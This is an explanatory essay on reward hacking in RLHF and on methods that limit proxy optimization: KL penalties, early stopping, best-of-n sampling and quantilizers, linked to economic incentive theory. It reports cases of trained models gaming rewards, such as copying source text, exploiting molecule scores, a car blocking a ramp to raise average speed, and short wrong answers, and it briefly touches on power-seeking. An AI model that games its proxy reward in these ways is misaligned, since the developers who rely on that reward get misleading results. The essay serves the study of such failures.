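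The policy stops changing when all three responses have the same reward after the penalty, because moving probability from one to another then gains nothing. At β = 1, the policy gives C about 35 times as often as the reference does. The logarithm of 35 is about 3.55, so the penalty cuts C's reward from 5 to 1.45. A is less common than under the reference, so it gets a small bonus that raises its reward from 1 to 1.45. B's reward also comes out at 1.45.

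The protection from the penalty depends heavily on how rarely the reference model gives the bad response. If C were a thousand times rarer, β = 0.5 would raise the expected true value to about 1.75 instead of lowering it to −1.66. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity. Even if the model switched entirely to a response that the reference gives one time in a million, the penalty would be about 13.8β, and a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh that.

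The penalty also doesn't depend on a response's true value. If C were as good as its score of 5, the best policy at each β would not change, and a developer who chose β = 2 would get the best response less than 1 percent of the time. A developer who uses a KL penalty is therefore assuming that when an unusual answer gets a very high score, the reward model is probably wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes a version of this bet. It defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy with the result that the true reward falls below what the base policy achieved. In the three-response example, the correlation between proxy reward and true value is about 0.79 under the reference policy and about −0.96 under the best policy for β = 0.5.

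Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy requires a smaller penalty. Their theory supports using the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence, because the χ² divergence increases far more when a policy makes rare behaviour common. If the policy gave only C, its KL divergence would be 6.9, but its χ² divergence would be 999.

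### Where the penalty came from

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took its KL penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. The paper appeared at a conference in 2017, before reward models trained on human judgments were common for text, and used handwritten rules as rewards. Jaques and colleagues first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, but 63 percent of the notes it generated were in excessively repeated passages. They then trained it further to follow rules from music theory, such as staying in key.

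The researchers didn't trust either the songs or the rules as a complete guide to good music. They wanted to fix particular faults while keeping the melodies varied and preserving what the network had learned from the songs. The repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes to which the original network assigned about the same probability as notes picked at random.

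The same paper used the method to design drug-like molecules, with less success. The model learned to exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for very short sequences and long carbon chains. The trained model still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though that score was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple molecules did well on other parts of the reward, and that carbon was already very common under the original model. A KL penalty does little to prevent an exploit when the reference policy already gives it a high probability.

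Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices. They used it to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue stories in a certain style and summarize articles. They gave several reasons for the penalty:

- It keeps the policy's answers varied.
- It keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid.
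- In the style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. The labelers judged only whether a text was, say, cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

Their summaries show the same weakness as the molecules. The models trained only by reinforcement learning copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The penalty did little to discourage copying because the starting model already copied some of the time.

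A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also found that as the penalty got weaker, people's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives only one reason for the KL penalty, which is to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. The penalty coefficient β was 0.02, so a one-point gain in score could offset the penalty for 50 nats of movement. Even with the penalty, the models got worse at some standard language tests, and the researchers reduced this decline by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

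The right β depends on why the developer uses the penalty. If the penalty only guards against the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers, a better reward model would justify a weaker one. But if it also keeps the text coherent or varied, the developer still needs it even when the reward model scores style perfectly.

### The reference policy as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the objective without a KL penalty is flawed because it does not account for variety. Under that objective, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In the paper's view, nobody wants a language model that produces one text forever, however good it is. Any errors in the reward are an additional problem.

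They also interpret the formula for π* as Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possibility before we see any evidence. We multiply each prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescale so that the total is 1. In the formula, the reference policy is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) represents how well y fits the evidence.

For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* is then the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. It produces the same distribution of texts as sampling from the original model and keeping only the inoffensive ones.

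In the three-response example, the prior odds are 700 to 1 in favour of A over C. At β = 1, the reward scores favour C by e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so A stays ahead by about 13 to 1. At β = 0.5, the same scores favour C by e⁸, or about 2,980 to 1, so C moves ahead by about 4 to 1. Lowering β amounts to treating the scores as far more reliable evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

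The derivation of π* showed that maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from π*. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is variational inference, a standard Bayesian method for approximating a posterior, the distribution that results from updating a prior on evidence. Training can therefore fail because the developer defined the wrong target or because the policy didn't reach it. Ziegler and colleagues saw the second kind of failure when they estimated the best possible reward for a small model at several distances from the reference. After 2 million practice texts, their policy was well short of that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

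Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that training with a KL penalty seems to succeed because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

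The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty has this form, but it doesn't make the result trustworthy. In ordinary inference, the weight of the evidence depends on how reliable its source is. Here the developer sets that weight by choosing β, usually without knowing how reliable the reward model is on answers it has never seen. At β = 0.5, the example is a correct Bayesian update on badly mistaken evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a mathematical result about where training would eventually converge only suggests what happens in practice.

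### Penalties, budgets and step limits

When a developer fixes β, the penalty per nat is constant and the rewards determine how far the policy moves. The developer can instead set a KL budget, which limits that distance directly. The best policy within the budget has the same form as π*, with β set to the value that uses up the budget exactly. In the example, a budget of 0.21 nats gives the same policy as β = 1.

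Ziegler and colleagues fixed β for summaries, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to aim for a divergence from the reference of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2 percent per update. They adjusted β because training runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference, which made the models hard to compare.

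A fixed penalty and a KL budget respond differently to changes in the scale of the scores. If every score in the example doubles, a fixed β of 1 has the effect that 0.5 had before, and the expected true value falls from 1.31 to −1.66 in the original units. A budget of 0.21 nats still produces the same policy. But if every gap between scores shrinks to a tenth, perhaps because the reward model barely distinguishes the answers, a fixed penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, while a budget lets it move as far as before in response to tiny differences.

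Training algorithms often contain another limit that is easy to confuse with these. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the model in small steps. Its clip ratio, set to 0.2, removes the reward for moving the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) more than about 20 percent from its value in the version of the model that generated the text. This keeps each step stable, but the updated policy generates the next batch of text, so the limit then applies from its new probabilities. If each response in the example were a single token, 38 increases of 20 percent would take C from 0.001 to nearly 1. InstructGPT trained on about 500 batches, so the clip ratio alone could not have kept it near the reference policy, and the KL penalty did that instead.

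A limit based on KL divergence may also not keep the policy close to the original model if it measures distance from the previous step. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which limits the size of each update but still solves the original problem of maximizing reward. Suppose β is 2, but each round of training measures divergence from the policy the last round produced. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(y)/2), so four rounds multiply them by exp(2r(y)). This gives the policy for β = 0.5, which has an expected true value of −1.66, even though every round used a penalty of 2 per nat.

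Some developers deliberately replace the reference policy with a more recent version of the model partway through training. This is called a reference reset, and it gives the model more room to learn. If each stage reached its best policy, three resets at β = 2 would lead to the same bad result. Real training does not have to go that far, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets led models to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

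## How do early stopping and mild optimization limit the pursuit of a proxy?

Early stopping means ending training before the model has fully maximized the proxy reward. The developer keeps the same reward but trains for fewer steps or goes back to an earlier saved version of the model. To choose the stopping point well, the developer has to know how the model's performance on the true objective changes during training. People could judge the model's answers at every stage, but reliable estimates take many judgments, which are expensive.

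### A model in place of the labelers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model instead of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from the InstructGPT work, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a language model against each proxy.

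As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe this in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A different curve fits each of their two methods:

- Best-of-n sampling: gain in gold score = d(a − c·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c (α and β in the paper) depend on the method and the proxy, and c is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers proposed the first formula from data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted their results well up to about 10 nats. They note that the second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

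These curves imply that a developer can tolerate an error of a factor of two in choosing the KL divergence at which to stop. Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses about 9 percent of the best possible gain with best-of-n and 5 percent with reinforcement learning, while stopping at twice the ideal loses about 17 and 8 percent. Stopping too early therefore loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. The gain disappears completely at 4 times the ideal divergence with best-of-n and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning.

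Random errors in the proxy can slow the gold score's rise without making it fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

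The decline was milder when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds, and retraining the reward model on fresh judgments between rounds, would add c·d·log k to the gold score. They haven't tested this, and the calculation assumes that a and c stay the same in every round.

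### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model itself doesn't change. A larger n means a harder search, so keeping n small has much the same purpose as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence from the starting policy as:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same expression as an upper bound. The true figure is lower when the n samples often include duplicates, which rarely happens with long texts.

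This happens constantly in the earlier three-response example, where A is passable, B is good, and C is bad but has the highest proxy reward. With n = 16, the actual divergence is about 1.19 nats. C is selected whenever it appears among the 16 samples, which happens 1.6 percent of the time, and the expected true value is 1.89. This value peaks at 1.90 when n is 11 and falls below the untrained model's when n exceeds 106.

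In this example, a KL-penalized policy at the same 1.19 nats has a much lower expected true value, 0.26, although its expected proxy reward is higher (2.38 instead of 2.04). It gives C 21 percent of the time because C's score is three points above B's. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of that lead makes no difference.

Two policies can therefore be equally far from the reference and still differ greatly in how much they exploit the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods were more similar at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

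### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different sizes, the proxy score at a given divergence from the starting policy rose but the gold score did not measurably change, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty only made the gold score settle sooner, so they describe its effect on that score as "akin to early stopping".

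If this result held generally, a developer could replace the penalty with a well-chosen stopping point. But Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. They also tested the penalty with only one size of language model and one size of proxy. Their training algorithm, PPO, already limits how fast the policy changes, and they don't know why this indirect limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit penalty did.

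The gold model is also easier for the proxies to match than real people would be. It is the same kind of model as the proxies, so it may share their mistakes. Human labelers can prefer answers that only look right, and the experiment leaves out this gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later measurements changed

Some training methods, such as the one by Rafailov and colleagues, learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao found for best-of-n, fits about equally well. So the rise and fall also appears outside the original setting, but these results don't show which formula is right.

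The original experiments gave no clear rule for how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

The theory assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of a reference policy chosen independently of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). The gain is also limited by the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Even with perfect use of the data, the gain cannot exceed the gain from the best of those responses, which grows roughly as σ√(2 log M). A KL budget larger than about log M therefore adds risk without raising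 the achievable gain. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose almost linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but linear growth in M or √M fitted much worse. They chose among answers they had already sampled, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the answers as a KL penalty would, and did not train a policy or use human labels.

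The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they turn into losses. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its average true reward given the data, so optimizing that proxy cannot lower the true reward on average, however large the budget. A real reward model can be overconfident about unfamiliar responses, and optimizing it can then lower the true reward.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found a similar decline when developers add two rewards together. In one example, a model that earned one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for a short response eventually gave short, wrong answers. Reducing the weight on the secondary reward delayed this collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. One model scored 0.22 with the summed rewards and 0.58 when brevity earned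 extra credit only for correct answers, on a measure of whether at least one of four attempts was correct.

One likely reason a small weight didn't help is that the training algorithm divides each group's rewards by their spread. When every answer in a group is wrong, only brevity distinguishes them, and the division cancels the weight on brevity. Reducing the weight then mostly gives the developer more time to stop training.

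### A stopping rule from geometry

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that doesn't require observing the true reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. Each policy is then a point in a shape with flat sides and corners. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which their expected value rises fastest, and θ is the angle between these two directions. This angle resembles Baker's measure of distortion, though Karwowski and colleagues don't cite him.

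Training that starts inside the shape moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape, for example when some action's probability reaches zero. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward. Each new side turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

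Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is φ + θ away from the path, so the true reward falls once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum.

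For example, if θ is 37 degrees, training should stop when the proxy rises at less than 60 percent of its maximum rate. Suppose the path meets a side where φ is 60 degrees, which reduces the rate to 50 percent of the maximum. Continuing could lower the true reward slightly. But if the true reward's direction lies between the proxy's and the path's, it is only 23 degrees from the path, and stopping gives up a large improvement. The developer doesn't know which case applies, so the rule stops training to avoid a possible decrease in true reward.

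Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. When they optimized the proxy fully, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most experiments had no fall to prevent, so this loss is hard to justify unless a fall would be very harmful. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

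To apply the rule, the developer needs an upper limit on θ and an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A limit that is too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but one that is too low can allow as much damage as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but accurate check, such as expert judgment. A developer who has such a check could also use it to choose the best saved version of the model.

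### Quantilizers

Mild optimization covers designs that seek a good outcome rather than the highest-scoring one. The main formal example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximizing a score by describing a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market. Such a system might cause a market crash because its goal doesn't penalize crashes.

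A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do or the answers a reference policy might give. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

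No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution π₀. If h(y) is the harm from action y that the proxy misses, and h is never negative, then:

expected harm = Σ π(y)·h(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q)·h(y) = (1/q) × expected harm under π₀

With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times the base distribution's, whichever actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward. The guarantee holds for every possible kind of harm only if the policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Within that limit, a policy maximizes expected proxy reward by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely.

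In the three-response example, C's proxy reward is 10 points higher than its true value, and the reference policy produces C one time in a thousand. The reference policy's expected harm is therefore 0.01, and the quantilizer's is at most 0.01/q.

| q | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.001 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
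| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.20 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 6.91 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The best q is 0.3 because B and C together make up exactly the top 30 percent of the reference policy's answers. Lowering q further only replaces B with C, since A is already gone. At q = 0.001 only C is left, and the bound allows up to 1,000 times the reference policy's harm, so it gives no protection.

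Under best-of-n, expected harm is at most n times the base distribution's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. This is because an answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. In the example, best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 both have an expected true value of about 1.89.

### Objections to quantilizers

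The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one in ten thousand. It can also miss good actions that are very rare in the base distribution. The case for this much caution is weaker when unusual actions are as likely to have hidden benefits as hidden harms.

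Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.5, it can make a particular sequence about a million times more likely. Harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor, so the developer would need to quantilize whole plans instead of single steps.

Whether a quantilizer would seek power also depends on its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. If all options start out equally likely and most of the high-scoring ones involve gaining power, an option picked at random from the high-scoring ones will usually be one that gains power. A base distribution in which such actions are rare avoids much of this problem, as long as q is not too small.

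*Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than something engineers could build. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem, and contrasts it with training AI systems to be risk-averse, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility. It is fairly easy to sample many answers from a language model and pick one at random from the top tenth, but harder to train a model to behave this way by itself or to find a safe base distribution for long tasks.

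### Satisficing and aspirations

A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that scores above a threshold. If the threshold in the three-response example is 2, both B and C qualify. A satisficer that chooses between them in proportion to their original probabilities does as well as the quantilizer with q = 0.3. One that chooses by coin toss has an expected true value of −1.5, and one that picks the highest score gets −5. The threshold alone doesn't rule out maximizing, so a satisficing design also needs a rule for choosing among acceptable options.

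Aspiration-based designs aim to meet a target expected score without exceeding it. This removes the reason to keep pushing the score higher, but many policies can meet the same target. In the example, always giving B meets a target of 2, and so does giving A three-quarters of the time and C the rest, but the first policy has a true value of 2 and the second has a true value of −0.5. To favor the first policy, the designer has to add another criterion, such as staying close to a reference policy.

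### What each method fixes

Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers and mild optimization among the alternatives to using a penalty to keep a policy close to a base policy. These approaches differ in what the developer must set and find out.

| Method | What the developer sets | What this limits | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The charge per nat, β | Movement that doesn't raise the proxy reward enough to pay for it | How far to trust a lead in proxy reward |
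| Early stopping | The step, divergence or rate of gain at which training ends | How far training goes along its path | Where the true objective peaks, or an upper limit on θ |
| Quantilizer | The fraction q | How much more likely any one answer can become | How much harm the base distribution does, and how many times that harm is acceptable |

The KL penalty and the quantilizer differ most in how they treat rare answers. Under a KL penalty, a policy can make one rare answer far more common while its divergence from the reference policy stays modest. In the example, the penalized policy has a divergence of 1.19 nats and gives C over 200 times as often as the reference policy does. The quantilizer with q = 0.3 has almost the same divergence but gives C only 3.3 times as often as the reference policy.

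In the example, a bad choice of q also does less damage than a bad choice of β. Halving q at most doubles the bound on harm, and going from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the true value only from 1.98 to 1.95. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowered it from 1.31 to −1.66.

The quantilizer's caution reduces the value it achieves if the high score is correct. If C's true value were 5, the quantilizer with q = 0.3 would achieve only 2.01, while the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.5 would achieve 3.40.

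## Can weak incentives and KL penalties be written as the same problem?

A worker who earns s + bP chooses actions a to maximize b·P(a) − C(a), because the salary s doesn't affect the choice. A policy trained with a KL penalty maximizes E[r] − β·KL. Dividing that objective by β doesn't change which policy is best, so the policy also maximizes:

(1/β)·E[r] − KL

The two objectives now have the same form, so we can match their terms one by one. We inferred this match from the two formulas and did not take it from the literature.

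| The worker's problem | The policy's problem |
|---|---|
| Actions a | Probabilities π(y) of each answer |
| Performance measure P(a) | Expected proxy reward E[r] |
| Incentive strength b | 1/β |
| Cost of effort C(a) | KL divergence from the reference policy |
| Default effort, where C is lowest | The reference policy, where KL is zero |
| Salary s, which doesn't affect effort | A constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the policy |
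| Fixed wage, b = 0 | Infinite β, so the policy stays at the reference |

Readers who move between the two fields can misread β. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) states the multitask worker's problem in machine-learning notation, with β as the contract that the principal posts. A larger β strengthens incentives in that paper but weakens them in a KL penalty.

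In that paper, β is also a list of rates, one for each task, whereas a KL penalty has a single coefficient. Raising that coefficient weakens the incentive to pursue every part of the proxy reward by the same factor. An employer can cut the commission on sales but keep the bonus for customer feedback, and no choice of KL coefficient can reproduce that change.

The table covers only the agent's half of the problem. In the principal's half, an employer chooses b or a developer chooses β. The employer chooses b to maximize V − C, because the salary has to compensate the worker for the cost of effort. Most of the comparison depends on whether the developer should likewise subtract KL from the true value when choosing β.

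### Economists who treat divergence as a cost

In most agency models, effort is a number of hours or units. In newer models, called flexible moral hazard models, the agent can choose any probability distribution over outcomes, at a cost that depends on the distribution. These models are much closer to training a policy.

*Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert 2018) studies an agent who can work too little and take too much risk. The agent chooses a distribution of outcomes, and the cost of that choice is the distribution's divergence from a default. In the benchmark model, debt loses the least value to these two problems because the variance of a security's payoff summarizes the loss, and debt has the lowest variance of any limited-liability security with the same expected payoff.

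With KL as the divergence, a short calculation shows why. Suppose a firm's project returns v, and the firm pays investors s(v) and keeps v − s(v). The firm can change the probabilities of different returns at a cost of θ per nat. Its best choice is then:

π(v) ∝ π₀(v)·exp((v − s(v))/θ)

This is the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, with the firm's share as the proxy reward and θ as β. If the firm owed more at one return than at another, it would shift probability away from the return with the larger payment. That effort is wasted, because the firm gains only at the investors' expense. The best security is therefore debt, which pays the same amount D at every return that can cover it and the whole return otherwise.

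In this work, economists treat divergence as a real cost that an agent bears and that counts in the total surplus. But the work doesn't support weak incentives, because the firm keeps every dollar above D and so has full-strength incentives there. The contract also depends on the project's actual return, so the performance measure matches the true objective in this model.

### The earlier example with a Gaussian policy

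In the earlier example of distortion, one unit of useful work added 5 to value and 4 to the measure, while one unit of gaming added 3 to the measure and nothing to value. To turn this into a training problem, suppose each answer has an amount of useful content y₁ and an amount of gaming y₂. Under the reference policy, y₁ and y₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is 4y₁ + 3y₂, and the true value is 5y₁.

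Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp((4y₁ + 3y₂)/β) gives another pair of normal distributions with variance 1, whose means are a₁ = 4/β and a₂ = 3/β. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is ½|a|², the same as the cost of effort in the earlier example. With b = 1/β, the expected true value is 20b and the divergence is 12.5b².

The best β depends on what the developer counts as a loss. The table shows the true value alone, the true value minus KL, and the true value minus a harm equal to a₂², the square of the average gaming.

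| β | KL (nats) | True value | True value minus KL | True value minus harm from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 1.25 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 0.9 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.45 | 61.7 | 44.4 | −17.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 312.5 | 100.0 | −212.5 | −125.0 |

If each nat of KL reduces the developer's value by one unit, the net value is 20b − 12.5b². It peaks at b = 0.8, or β = 1.25, which is the economists' answer. If KL doesn't reduce the developer's value, the true value is 20/β. Lowering β then always raises it, so no positive β is best, even though the proxy is as distorted as before and gaming grows in proportion to the useful work.

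If KL costs nothing but gaming does harm, the net value is 20b − 9b². This peaks at b = 10/9, or β = 0.9, and training leaves the developer worse off than the reference policy once β falls below 0.45. More generally, if each nat costs c and each squared unit of gaming costs h, the best coefficient is:

β = 1.25c + 0.9h

The two losses add up, and the best β is zero when both are zero. For an intermediate β to be best, the harm also has to grow faster than the benefit. If each unit of gaming did a constant harm k, the net value would be (20 − 3k)b, which is linear in b. The developer should then optimize as hard as possible when k is below about 6.7, and not at all when it is above.

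The economic argument for a weak but positive incentive therefore applies here only when something besides KL makes strong optimization harmful. In the earlier three-response example, the true value peaked at β = 1.5 because the bad response C quickly became common as the penalty weakened. The peak came from C's harm to the true objective, and the KL penalty was only a means of avoiding that harm.

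In some cases KL may measure a real loss. A developer who wants varied answers, or who relies on the reference policy for coherent text, loses something when the policy moves away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty this way when their labelers judged only the style of a text. But the loss need not be proportional to KL, or the same per nat in every direction.

In the example with harmful gaming, the net value is d(5.66 − 0.72d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. A linear gain and a quadratic harm are enough to produce that shape, but the match doesn't show that they produced it in those experiments.

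### When the best choice is no training

Holmström and Milgrom's case for offering no incentive pay at all carries over more easily, because it depends on whether rewarded work displaces more valuable unrewarded work, not on how much the agent dislikes effort.

In a KL-penalized policy, displacement comes from how qualities correlate in the reference policy's answers. Suppose a proxy rewards only how thorough an answer is, y₁, and ignores how easy it is to follow, y₂. Under the reference policy, thorough answers tend to be harder to follow, with a correlation of −0.5. The KL-penalized policy then loses half a unit of y₂ for each unit of y₁ it gains, because this keeps it as close as possible to the reference. The multitask model has the same rate of displacement when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5.

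If a unit of thoroughness is worth 1 and a unit of clarity is worth 2.5, each unit of y₁ gives the developer a net loss of 0.25. The loss begins with the first step of training, so the developer should leave the model as it is, just as the employer should pay a fixed wage. If a unit of clarity were worth less than 2, every step would help, and again no positive β would be best unless strong optimization had some other drawback.

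A version of this test applies to any proxy. Light training changes the average true value by about Cov(r, v)/β, where r is the proxy reward, v is the true value, and the covariance is taken over answers from the reference policy. It therefore helps if the covariance is positive and harms if it is negative.

### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw and colleagues build a definition of reward hacking on the same quantity. They want the definition to exclude proxies that were never reasonable. Optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward would give terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking a good proxy. They also want a clear threshold, since a mediocre policy hasn't necessarily hacked anything. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, so nearly every proxy in use counted as hackable.

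Their comparison with a base policy, described earlier, meets both requirements. The correlation ρ between proxy and true reward must be positive under the base policy, and a policy optimized for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

For example, one of their simulations has a few automated cars among human drivers merging onto a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed stops its car on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it, so the highway traffic never has to slow down. The average speed rises even though the cars on the ramp never arrive.

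Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let ΔV and ΔR be the changes in expected true reward and proxy reward relative to the base policy π₀, and let σ_V and σ_R be the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. Then:

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ)·[ΔR/σ_R − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

Here χ² is the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) over all answers, minus 1. The proof rescales both rewards to a standard deviation of 1, then splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part with variance 1 − ρ². A policy at a given χ² from the base can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the part that follows the true reward.

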